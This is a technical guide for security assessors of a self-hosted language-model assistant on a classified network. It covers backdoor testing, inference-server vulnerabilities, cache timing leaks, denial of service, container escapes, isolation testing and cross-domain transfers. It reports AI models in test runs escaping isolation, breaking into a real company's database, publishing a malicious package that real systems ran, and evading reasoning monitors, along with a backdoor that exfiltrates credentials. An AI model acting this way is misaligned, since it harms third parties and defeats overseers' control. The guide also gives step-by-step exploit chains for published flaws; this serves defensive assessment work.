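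Monitoring works best when the bad behavior is an action. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarizes experiments with SilentCall, a backdoor that made an agent send out credentials while doing its normal work. Standard alignment benchmarks missed it, but monitoring the agent's actions could catch it. A false summary is much harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary mistake. The office could have a program compare every quantity in an answer with the report it cites. It could also have someone check a sample of summaries against the original reports each week, since the program would not notice if a summary left out a shortage.

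Cleaning the model is less promising. In one of Souly's experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive such training. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### What the assessor can write

"The model contains no backdoors" is not defensible, and "the model passed backdoor testing" is nearly as bad, because an authorizing official may read it the same way. The assessor could write something like this:

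> The contractor obtained the base model from its developer's account, and every file matched the developer's published hashes. We do not know what web text the developer trained it on. We ran Microsoft's backdoor scanner and 500 test questions and found no sign of a backdoor. Published results for the scanner cover models of up to 14 billion weights, and this model has 70 billion. Those results are best for backdoors that produce a fixed response. Our result therefore does not exclude a backdoor, especially one that alters summaries on a particular topic. We recommend authorization only while the assistant has no outside connection and cannot change records, and while staff check quantities and shortages against the original reports.

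A second assessor could verify each of these sentences. The statement gives no probability because any figure would depend on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 such models had a backdoor and the scanner caught 88 percent of these backdoors. A pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. If the scanner caught 10 percent of the subtler backdoors, a pass would lower the chance of one of those only to about 1 in 1,100.

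A suspected backdoor fits awkwardly in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), because nobody can set a date for fixing something that may not exist. The plan could include a commitment to run newer detectors on the stored weights every six months, which takes little effort because the file does not change.

If malicious models are rare, a detector's alarm could easily be false, as with the file scanners. The cyber test team should put the suspected trigger into ordinary questions and see whether the answers get worse. If they do, the office should choose another model. A model that leaves out shortages at one depot is unfit for the job even if the fault is a natural trojan that nobody planned.

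## Testing the software that serves the model

A model with no backdoor can still be unsafe, because staff reach it only through the inference server. A flaw in that server could expose one person's Secret text to another or stop the assistant from answering. Suppose the contractor has chosen vLLM, a popular open-source inference server.

### The path of one request

Suppose a clerk asks which depots ran short of tires in March. The user interface adds the relevant passages from the document store to the question and sends both to the inference server as one request.

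The server first checks for a valid API key, which is a long password for programs. Red Hat's setup instructions include a simple test. A request with the right key should succeed, one with no key should get error 401, and one with a wrong key should get error 403.

A server can pass this test and still be open to anyone on the network. vLLM's own guidance, *Security*, warns that the key protects only some of the server's addresses. Users can query the model through "/invocations" without a key, and "/update_weights" can change the model. The guidance recommends a reverse proxy, a program that stands in front of the server and passes on requests only to approved addresses. The tester should therefore try every documented address without a key, both through the proxy and directly.

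The key that controls access to the serving software can be a weak point. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default key or needed none. An older vLLM flaw, which vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32444* lists with a severity of 7.5, let attackers work out the key by timing the server's replies.

Next the server parses the request, turning the incoming bytes into data it can use. This is risky if the server accepts the sender's stated data size without checking it. For example, vLLM can accept ready-made tables of numbers instead of text, and a table of a few hundred bytes can have a stated size of hundreds of gigabytes. vLLM now refuses tables above about 2 gigabytes by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a related flaw, in which a new version of PyTorch stopped checking some of these tables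 by default, so a malicious table could corrupt vLLM's memory. The assistant needs only text, so the tester should send a table, an image and a sound file, and the server should refuse all three. The tester should also send thousands of malformed requests, a method called fuzzing, and watch for crashes.

The request then waits in a queue until the GPUs have room. A queue without a limit can grow until nobody gets an answer. To check for a limit, the tester sends more requests than the server can handle and sees whether it promptly rejects the extra ones.

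Before the model reads a request, the chat template arranges it and a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Fogel and colleagues tried one of their altered templates with three models on four servers, including vLLM and Ollama. With the trigger present, accuracy fell below 10 percent in every combination, so changing servers would not have helped. The assessor should compare the arranged text with the approved template's output, and should also type the template's special markers into an ordinary question. If the server treats them as real markers, a user could pass off their own text as the developer's instructions, a form of prompt injection.

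The server keeps intermediate results in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache and processes several people's requests together. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that let one request corrupt the cache that another was using. The second user got a fluent answer with a wrong number, and the server reported no error. Three quite different attacking prompts produced identical errors, so the attacker could not choose the wrong answer. A wrong stock level that looks right would still be harmful to a logistics office.

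To check whether other requests affect the model's answers, the assessor can run the 500 test questions one at a time, then again while other requests are running, with random sampling off both times. A few answers may differ because of harmless rounding. To distinguish rounding from a bug, Zhao and colleagues look at the first word that changed. They attribute the change to rounding if the old and new words had nearly equal scores, and suspect a bug if the old word had become unlikely.

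The cache can also leak information through timing. If two requests begin with the same text, the server reuses its earlier work and answers the later one sooner. Someone with direct access to the server could guess the start of another person's request and time the reply to see whether the guess was right. vLLM can prevent this by adding a secret value for each user to the cache, but the web interface has to supply that value with every request.

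Error messages may reveal file paths, memory addresses or pieces of other users' text. To check for this, the tester should send malformed and oversized requests and read the replies.

Finally, the server writes a log entry. The web interface probably uses one key for all users, so the server's log may show only that a question came from the interface. The tester should log in as a test user, ask about a nonsense word, and search the logs for that word next to the test user's name. The logs should also include refused and cancelled requests, because an attacker's early attempts will often be among them.

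### Published flaws, and whether a scan would have shown them

Triton is NVIDIA's inference server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker with no password could have taken it over:

1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton returns an error message that includes the name of a private area of its own memory.
2. Triton lets users name a memory area for it to read from and write to, which saves time with large inputs. The attacker gives the private name, and Triton does not check who owns that area.
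3. The attacker can now read and change the server's internal data, and can use this to run code.

No single step looks very serious. An assessor who saw the error message might have called it a minor finding or not recorded it at all.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, lets users upload and convert model files, but it did not check the size a file declared. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that an attacker could upload a small file labelled as holding a million numbers. Ollama would read past the end of the file into whatever was next in memory, such as other users' questions and stored passwords, and save that data as part of the new model. The attacker could then tell Ollama to upload the model to another server. On an isolated Secret network, that server would have to be on the same network, where a dishonest insider could still retrieve the data.

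A third flaw, in vLLM, let attackers run code through a component that moves cached data between servers. It affects only installations that use that component with an older version of the vLLM engine.

The scores and versions below come from TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool*, OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025).

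| Server | Severity | Versions affected | What a routine version scan would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 8.1 for the main flaw | Before 25.07 | Nothing until August 2025, then a correct match |
| Ollama | 9.1 | Before 0.17.1 | Nothing until May 2026, then a correct match |
| vLLM | 9.8 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | A critical match, even on servers that don't use the component |

The scan would have worked about as well as anyone could expect for Triton, because NVIDIA published the warning and the fix together on August 4, 2025, after Wiz reported the flaws privately in May.

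Ollama's case is worse because its developers published the fix on February 25, 2026, but the flaw wasn't listed in the public catalogue until early May. For more than two months, a scanner would have missed the flaw, while anyone who read the code changes could have worked out the attack. Cyera's researchers had warned Ollama that without a security label on the fix, users wouldn't know it was urgent. An office that installed every new version would have been safe, but would have had to retest the model's answers each time.

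An assessor should also check the actual machine, because published accounts of Ollama conflict. GCVE describes it as accepting connections only from its own machine by default, while Cyera reports that it accepts them from anywhere. An assessor can find out which is true of a particular server in a minute by listing its open ports.

Sometimes a scan finds a flaw that has no patch. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes one in LMCache, an add-on that manages vLLM's cache. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the add-on's server listens on an address that other machines can reach. The office could restrict the address or remove the add-on, and record its choice in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M).

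Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM and another server, SGLang, for eight hours each and reported 15 possible vulnerabilities. Developers had confirmed ten of these, but only two had catalogue numbers, so scanners would have missed nearly everything the team found.

### How a long request can block everyone else

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users. Language models are easy targets because of the KV cache. For every token in a request, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of its "key-value heads", the parts that let it refer back to earlier text. The memory per token is therefore:

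2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The head dimension is the length of each list. Suppose the assistant's model has 80 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128, and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. If the model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, a request of that length needs about 43 gigabytes.

Suppose also that the office's server has four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 320 in total. The weights take up 140 gigabytes and other working data takes 30, which leaves 150 for the cache. Three of the longest requests fit, and a fourth has to wait. An ordinary question with its passages and answer might come to 8,000 tokens, or 2.6 gigabytes, so the same memory could serve 57 of those at once. One of the longest requests uses as much memory as 16 ordinary ones, and a clerk could send one without meaning any harm by pasting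 in a very long manual.

The assessor can use these figures to ask for specific limits:

| Limit | Example | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request, including the answer | 16,000 | No request needs more than 5.2 GB |
| Answers per request | 1 | Nobody can multiply that figure |
| Requests in progress per user | 2 | One user can hold 10.5 GB, or 7% of the cache |
| Requests in progress overall | 28 | The total stays under 150 GB |

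The limit on answers per request is easy to overlook. By default, a program can request up to 16,384 alternative answers to the same question from vLLM, although the assistant never needs more than one. At 1,000 tokens each, those answers would need 5.4 terabytes of memory. vLLM's guidance for public servers is a limit such as 64 or 128, but even 128 answers would need 42 gigabytes, nearly as much as the longest single request.

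The server or the proxy has to enforce these limits, because anyone who can send requests directly can bypass a limit set on the web page. To test them, the assessor sends a request of 17,000 tokens, then a request for two answers, then three requests at once from the same account. The server or the proxy should refuse the first two requests and one of the three sent together.

Memory limits will not stop every attack. Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests to vLLM. In the baseline period, 3,618 requests finished, and the first word typically arrived after 12 milliseconds. Then a ninth client began sending an unusual but valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 ordinary requests got even a first word. The server didn't crash or report an error, and it recovered as soon as the attack stopped.

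Limiting the number of requests in progress would not have helped, since the attacker had only one. Zhao and colleagues withheld the exact settings, but they describe the attack as "multi-completion", so limiting each request to one answer might well have blocked it. The cyber test team should repeat the experiment with every optional setting that the proxy lets through, and measure how long other users wait.

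Bugs can also get around the limits. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes one in vLLM's support for an image-reading model. In versions 0.10.2 through 0.24, the bug let attackers without a password use up the server's memory.

Most people on a Secret network are authorized staff, so an accident is more likely than an attack. The same limits protect against both and take little effort to set.

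### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means building an imitation of a model from its answers. The attacker sends many questions, saves the replies, and trains another model to reproduce them. The copy will be imperfect, but it may be good enough on the subjects the questions covered. Some servers also report the scores the model gave to other possible words. These scores reveal more per question than the text alone, so the office should switch them off unless the application needs them.

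Rate limits slow attempts to extract a copy of the model by questioning it. Suppose a useful copy takes 100,000 questions. At 60 questions an hour, one account would need 69 days of constant use, but ten accounts would need only a week. The limit cannot stop a patient group, but it gives administrators time to notice an account that asks questions all night, provided somebody reads the logs. It should apply to each user rather than each network address, because all requests from the web interface come from one address.

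Extraction is a minor risk for the document assistant because anyone can download its base model, so a thief would gain only the contractor's further training. Extraction matters much more for a model that a company or the government has kept private. However, an attacker who can exploit a flaw like Triton's can copy the model file directly instead of asking the model questions. Copying a 140-gigabyte file over a fast internal network takes a few minutes, and a limit on questions does not prevent this.

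Another kind of extraction targets the training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that models can memorize rare sequences and reveal training examples. If the office ever trained the assistant on Secret reports, a user might be able to extract passages they lack permission to see in the document store. A rate limit is poor protection because one successful question could be enough. Keeping the reports in the document store is safer because the interface can check each user's permissions there.

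### What the STIGs cover

Several Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) apply to the assistant's server. The vendor Precision Federal counts more than 700 checks for a typical language-model server, including about 395 for the Linux operating system, 100 for Kubernetes (software that manages containers), and 260 for applications in general. The January releases include a new STIG for NGINX, which many organizations use as a reverse proxy (Corsec, 2026).

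These checks are worth doing because many of the attacks above would fail if the proxy and network settings were right. But a server could pass the Linux and Kubernetes checks with "/invocations" open, 16,384 answers allowed per request, and an altered chat template, because neither guide was written with those features in mind. The application STIG includes a general check that the program authenticates its users. An assessor who knows vLLM will think to apply it to "/invocations", but others will probably test the login page instead.

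Federal systems must use approved cryptographic methods, and vLLM's guidance warns that its default method for hashing images is not one of them. If the model runs across several servers, the traffic between them is unencrypted. Putting those servers on an isolated network is sensible but does not satisfy a rule that requires encryption.

A few STIGs mention AI. STIG Viewer's *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable ChatGPT connection for Apple Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a rule meant to keep military data on phones from reaching a commercial cloud. The rule controls who may use an outside model but does not help anyone running a model.

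As of early December 2026, there appears to be no STIG for vLLM, Triton, Ollama or inference servers in general. Outsiders can't confirm this because access to the official library generally requires a government smart card, according to Comply Defense's *Security Technical Implementation Guide*. A vendor can propose a STIG for its own product. According to MITRE's *Vendor STIG Process Guide*, the vendor then has 90 days from the Defense Information Systems Agency's approval to submit a complete first draft.

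Even a good STIG might become outdated quickly. vLLM went from version 0.8 to version 0.25 in about a year and a half, and a new version can add addresses that the old checks don't cover.

MITRE's *SAFE-AI* helps assessors match threats against AI to the government's catalogue of controls, and CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) adapts a civilian set of security practices to language models. Both guides are too broad to replace a list of settings for a particular server.

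Until such a list appears, the office can write its own under CM-6, the control on configuration settings. One page would be enough for the assistant. It would list the addresses the proxy allows, the four request limits, the approved cryptographic settings and the hash of the chat template, each with a test that someone who has never used vLLM could run.

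## Isolating the inference endpoint

Limits and approved addresses control what a request can do once it arrives at the inference server. They do not control which machines can send a request, or where the server can send data afterwards. Security plans often call the inference endpoint, the network address at which a model receives requests and returns outputs, "isolated". An assessor can't test that word, but can test three claims that it usually stands for:

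- Only approved machines can reach the model.
- The model's server can reach only approved machines.
- Nobody who shares its hardware can learn what staff ask or what the model answers.

Any of these can be false while the other two are true. For example, a server that can't send anything out may still accept questions from every computer on the Secret network.

### The allowed connections

Segmentation divides a network into zones with firewalls between them. Under control SC-7(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, the firewalls should block all traffic in both directions except listed connections. Listing what to block instead leaves an opening wherever somebody forgot to list a machine.

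The document assistant needs only a few connections. The inference server never has to contact the document store, because the user interface does that.

| Allowed connection | Claim | Test that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff computers to the user interface | Staff can't reach the other servers | Scan every port on those servers from a clerk's computer |
| User interface to the document store | The store answers only the interface | Query the store from the inference server |
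| User interface to the proxy, and proxy to the inference server | Every question passes through the proxy | Send a question straight to the inference server from the interface's machine |
| All servers to the log server | Servers can add log entries but not delete them | Try to delete an entry with a server's own credentials |
| Administrators' machine to all servers | Nobody can manage the servers from elsewhere | Try an administrator's login from a clerk's computer |
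| No others | The inference server can't start any other connection | Try to contact a test machine from inside the model's container |

For the last test, the tester should set up a machine elsewhere on the Secret network, confirm that an ordinary computer can reach it, and then try to reach it from the container. An easy mistake is to try a public website instead, which will fail whatever the office's firewall rules are, because a Secret network has no route to the internet. The attempts should include name lookups and both versions of the internet protocol, because administrators sometimes write a rule that covers only web traffic over one version.

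The inference server has no reason to contact anything except the log server, so any attempt to contact anything else should alert a person, even if the firewall blocks it.

### Test environments that were online by mistake

In 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations from test environments that should have had no internet connection. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they attack a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the environments, which were built by an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

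Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

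In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January, about six months before anyone noticed the open connection. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Both companies believed the environments were sealed, so a network diagram drawn at the time would presumably have shown them that way. Someone could have disproved this in seconds by trying to open a public website from inside one. Instead, the models found the connection during runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

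Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's interface, keep access keys outside the environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close human supervision. Anthropic's own computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

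On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Connection tests would not have caught this flaw because they only check for known paths, so an office also needs monitoring and a second barrier.

Monitoring works better if it doesn't depend on the model's account of events. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A firewall log would still have recorded the connections.

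The document assistant is much less likely to attack anyone, since it only writes text and nobody asks it to break into systems. But its administrators could make the same configuration mistake, and an attacker who took over the inference server could use the open connection.

### Containers and the 2025 NVIDIA escape

Containers on one host machine all share its operating system kernel. To use a GPU, a container also needs help from software on the host. For NVIDIA's GPUs, that software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could use the toolkit to take over the host:

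1. The attacker builds a container image with a malicious library in it, and adds a setting that makes programs load that library.
2. Someone starts the container, and the toolkit runs a setup program on the host with full privileges.
3. The setup program picks up the attacker's setting from the image and loads the library.
4. The attacker's code now runs with full control of the host.

The Dockerfile for the image needs only three lines. The flaw has a severity of 9.0 and affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. Three days later, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw but rated its technical impact "total".

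Blocking network traffic does not stop this attack, because the malicious code arrives inside the image. Wiz advises administrators to ignore internet exposure when they decide which machines to patch first. An attacker would still have to get a malicious image onto the Secret network. But the infected LiteLLM images of October 2026 came from an official source, so even a careful contractor could have brought one in.

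The toolkit runs on the host, like the GPU driver, so a scan of the assistant's containers wouldn't list it. The assessor should check the toolkit's version on the host. The tester can also start a harmless image that uses the same technique to write a file on the host. If the file appears, the container isn't isolated from the host.

Ordinary container limits also need testing. The model's container should run without administrator rights, access only the GPUs it uses, and have no write access to its own program files or to the software that manages containers. A tester with a command line inside the container can try to break each limit in a few minutes.

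Wiz had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before, and argues that containers should never be the only barrier. It recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The extra barrier matters most when several systems share a host. If the assistant has a server to itself, an escape exposes little Secret text that the attacker couldn't already reach, although it would make the attacker harder to detect and remove.

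### What neighbors on the same hardware can learn

Because GPUs are expensive, organizations often share them. With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. With NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), administrators divide one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own route through the memory system. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* says MIG provides hardware-level isolation that time-slicing lacks. If a security plan mentions a "shared GPU", the assessor should find out which sharing method the plan uses.

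Even MIG leaves some hardware shared. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. Its counters track how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory, so that busy regions can be moved closer to the GPU. All MIG partitions share these counters. By filling them or leaving them alone, a program in one partition could send data to a program in another at about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5 percent of the bits wrong.

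At that speed, a 2,000-word report would take about 11 seconds to leak, and the assistant's 140-gigabyte model file would take more than four years. This requires the attacker to have a program on both sides. A single spying program revealed much less. It could identify its neighbor's language model with roughly 90 percent accuracy and estimate the length of the neighbor's input to within 4.6 tokens on average.

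NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share the high-speed link between chips. The researchers reply that the attack doesn't require a shared link. NVIDIA's answer is reasonable for input lengths, which reveal little. It is less convincing when two programs deliberately pass Secret text between users with different permissions, because the partition is there to prevent that.

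The assistant needs four whole GPUs, so it would not run in a MIG partition, but another office might use other GPUs in the same machine. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) shows that a program on one GPU can detect activity on another by timing its own access to the host's memory. Access normally took 845 nanoseconds. It took 336 nanoseconds longer when the other GPU used the same memory controller, and only 0.3 nanoseconds longer when the other GPU used a different one. The program could still detect the activity when it ran in a container.

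Keeping tenants on separate memory controllers removes that signal. A simpler option is for the office to run nothing else on the server. An assessor can disprove a claim of sole use by listing every container and virtual machine on the host.

### Shared prompt caches

Even on a dedicated server, the assistant's users may share the inference server's cache. If they do, one user can check guesses about another's request by measuring how long the server takes to respond.

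Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight of them. At seven, one customer's prompt could speed up the reply to an unrelated customer. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so the results are out of date, but the office can copy the test:

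1. One test account sends 5,000 random letters, separated by spaces so that each letter is one token.
2. A second account sends a prompt that begins with the same 4,750 letters and ends differently, and the tester times the first word of the reply.
3. The second account also sends completely new random prompts, for comparison.
4. The tester collects 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and checks whether the matching prompts are reliably faster.

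If the second user's responses are faster when the first user has already sent the same prompt, the two users share a cache. If they aren't faster, the tester should repeat the test with one account playing both roles. This should produce a clear difference in response time when caching is on. If it doesn't, either the cache is off or the timings are too noisy, and the first result is little evidence that the users have separate caches.

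The test should also take place when few people in the office are using the assistant. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, but almost disappears when the server is busy. Their tests included a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. The assistant is close to the worst case because it runs a large model with long inputs and few users. A test at the busiest hour might pass only because queueing hides the time difference.

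An attacker still has to guess the text. Pennas and colleagues masked personal details in real prompts and had a small language model fill them in. The model recovered at least some of the details in up to 52.5 percent of the prompts that contained any. This figure measures how guessable the details were, not how often a complete timing attack succeeds. The assistant would be harder to attack if it put the copied passages before the question, because an attacker would first have to reproduce those passages exactly. The most likely attacker is a colleague who can already read the same reports and wants to know what someone asked about them.

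Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak but slows replies. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the wait for the first word typically grew by roughly 45 percent with a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. It proposes keeping the shared cache and delaying replies only after someone has made suspiciously many guesses. This could be worthwhile for a large commercial service. In an office, waiting 1.5 seconds instead of one matters little, and separate caches are easier to test than a system that has to recognize suspicious behavior.

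### Tools and connectors

So far the assistant can only write text. The assessment changes once it has tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending a message or running code. The Internet Security Alliance (2026) ranks tool use as the highest combined risk that AI brings to critical infrastructure, because it "converts an incorrect output into a potentially incorrect action".

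A tool normally works through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The model can do anything that account can do. For example, the logistics office might add a tool for drafting transfer orders, and an administrator might save time by reusing an existing account that can also approve them. The assistant's instructions may limit it to writing drafts, but nothing in the ordering system enforces that limit. If the model misreads a stock level, it could approve an order that sends 40 pallets of tires to the wrong depot.

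A service account can also let users get around their permissions. If the account can read every report, a clerk who isn't allowed to open one could ask the assistant to summarize it. The tool has to check the clerk's permissions each time.

The Department of Defense advises organizations to limit the types of transactions that users and systems can carry out. To test these limits, the assessor should log in as the service account and try to approve an order, delete a record and open a restricted report. Asking the model to do these things is a much weaker test, because the model may refuse a request but comply when it is worded differently. An attacker could hide the wording that works in a document.

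Tools that run code need the strictest limits, since code can do anything that the account and the network allow. They should run in a separate container with no network connection or stored passwords, which the system deletes after each task. The tester should repeat the connection tests from inside that container, because tests from the inference server's container don't show whether this one is isolated.

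Many offices add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. The Internet Security Alliance lists unvetted MCP servers and broad standing permissions among the main ways attackers get in. Each connector adds at least one row to the table of allowed connections. If another team runs the connector, that team can change what it does after the assessment, so the office should approve a specific version and require notice of updates.

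### Vendor access and the choice of host

Vendors often want remote access for support, and some inference servers send usage statistics to their developers unless an administrator turns this off. Those messages can leave the contractor's unclassified network, though not the Secret network. The assessor should record the server's traffic while it starts, answers questions and crashes, and account for every destination.

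Crash reports need particular care because they may contain whatever was in memory, including parts of Secret reports. Emailing one to the vendor would be a transfer between classification levels. The vendor's technician should therefore have the right clearance and work on the office's equipment, using a login that an administrator enables for the visit and disables afterwards.

How much of the endpoint's isolation an assessor can check depends on who runs the hardware. The office could use an air-gapped server, which has no direct or indirect connection to the internet. It could also rent machines in a government cloud region or send its questions to a model that the vendor runs.

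| | Air-gapped server | Government cloud region | Vendor-hosted endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the firewall rules | The office | The office for its own machines, the provider for everything beneath them | The vendor |
| Who may share the hardware | Nobody, if the office owns it | Other government customers | The vendor's other customers |
| Who has physical access | People the office admits | The provider's staff | The vendor's staff or its cloud provider's |
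| What the assessor can test directly | All the claims | Connections, caches and tools, but not who shares the hardware | Mostly what test accounts can observe |
| Who installs security updates | The office, by hand | Both | The vendor |

The Department of Defense requires an on-premises server to go through the full authorization process and a cloud service to meet separate cloud security requirements. Officials can reuse a cloud service's existing authorization, but whether it suffices depends on its level. Approval under FedRAMP, the civilian government's program for cloud services, counts only as IL2, which covers public information, so a vendor's FedRAMP authorization does not show that its service is fit for Secret reports.

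With a vendor-hosted endpoint, the office depends most on documents and contract terms. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) warn that such services can expose sensitive information. A vendor can reduce the risk by running its model in an authorized Secret cloud. The assessor could then run the two-account cache test but would have to rely on the vendor's evidence about which staff can read the logs.

The air-gapped server is easiest to test, but it may be the slowest to get security updates. For example, if nobody carries in a new version of the container toolkit, the server stays vulnerable to the 2025 container escape. The office should choose its own server only if it has an administrator with time to bring in updates every month and repeat the tests. Otherwise, a government cloud region is probably safer, even though the assessor can check less of it.

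## Data flows across classification levels

When an administrator carries a software update to an air-gapped server, data moves from an unclassified network to a Secret one. Moving data in the other direction is much harder to justify. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out the two classical rules in the 1970s, in work for the Air Force at the research organization MITRE:

- Nobody may read information above their clearance.
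- Nobody working at a higher level may write to a lower one.

The ban on writing down matters as much as the more obvious ban on reading up. A clerk with a Secret clearance may lawfully open a Secret report, and without the ban on writing down, she or a malicious program running under her account could copy it into an unclassified file that anyone can open. The document assistant may therefore read both unclassified manuals and Secret reports, but it may not send its answers to the unclassified network.

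People mark a new document at the level of its most sensitive source. If the assistant receives nine unclassified passages and one Secret passage, its answer starts out as Secret, even if the question was about tire prices. A human author could show that one paragraph came only from unclassified sources and mark it unclassified. The office can't show this for the assistant, because every passage in the model's input can affect every word of the answer. This practice is safe, but it will produce many "Secret" answers that contain nothing secret and that the office can't easily share.

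### Devices that connect the networks

Cross-domain solutions are the approved way to exchange data between networks at different levels. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, describes three types:

| Type | How it works | Possible use for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends keystrokes down and a picture of the screen up, but no files | Office staff could view the contractor's test results from a Secret computer |
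| Transfer | Moves data in one or both directions and filters it | Bringing in the model file |
| Multi-level | Stores labelled data and controls access to it | A document store that holds reports at several levels |

A cross-domain solution inspects the content of data moving between classification levels, permits only a few services, and can change the label on data when an approved policy allows it. A firewall cannot replace it, because firewalls connect networks at the same level and mostly inspect packets, the small units in which data travels.

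The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the government's classified systems, sets the security requirements for these devices and oversees their testing. The requirements are called "Raise the Bar", and NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* applies them to every device that protects US classified information or that a company sells for export. The agency updates them annually. The detailed versions are on restricted government sites, but Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor's page, lists some common design principles:

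- Data travels over one-way links. The sending side ends the original network connection and the receiving side starts a new one, so an attacker has no continuous connection to exploit.
- Developers build each filter independently, so that one mistake doesn't defeat them all.
- Nothing can bypass the filters.

A device must pass laboratory tests and appear on the NSA's approved list before it connects to a classified network. Testers then examine the installed device, which must be re-accredited every year. Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. The logistics office should therefore use an existing one, preferably through a provider that runs such devices for many organizations. The authorizing officials on both sides may have to approve the connection.

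### Filtering tables, text and weights

Data can move to a lower classification level only after an authorized reviewer or an approved set of rules has determined that it isn't Secret. How well a filter can enforce this depends on the data's format.

Suppose the office sends a supplier a table of orders each night. Every row has a 13-digit stock number, one of 40 depot codes and a quantity from 1 to 9,999. The filter can check each field and reject any row with an invalid value. Someone could still hide a message in the quantities, but only at about 13 bits per row, and doing so would make the orders wrong.

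Free text is much harder to filter. "The trucks leave the northern depot on Thursday" contains no suspicious words, but it could be Secret, depending on which trucks they are and where they are going. A filter can search for classification markings and forbidden terms, but it can miss text that lacks them, either because a leaker left them out or because the author was careless.

Machine learning helps, but not enough to make releases automatic. Gelbard and Hamilton tested several models in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, and the best identified just over 70 percent of the Top Secret documents in a set of declassified papers. A filter with that success rate would miss nearly three in ten. They had limited training data and warn that the human labels were uncertain, so a better model may be possible, but uncertain labels also make it hard to prove that a better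 model is right.

Weights are even harder to filter. A filter can confirm that a file is valid safetensors and that each block has the expected dimensions, but it can't detect whether the numbers encode a Secret report, because almost any number is a permissible weight. Someone could replace the last bit of each of the assistant's 70 billion weights, which would change almost every weight by less than 1 percent and might barely affect the answers. Those bits could hold 8.75 gigabytes of stolen text, or more than 700,000 reports of 2,000 words each.

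### The model file moving up

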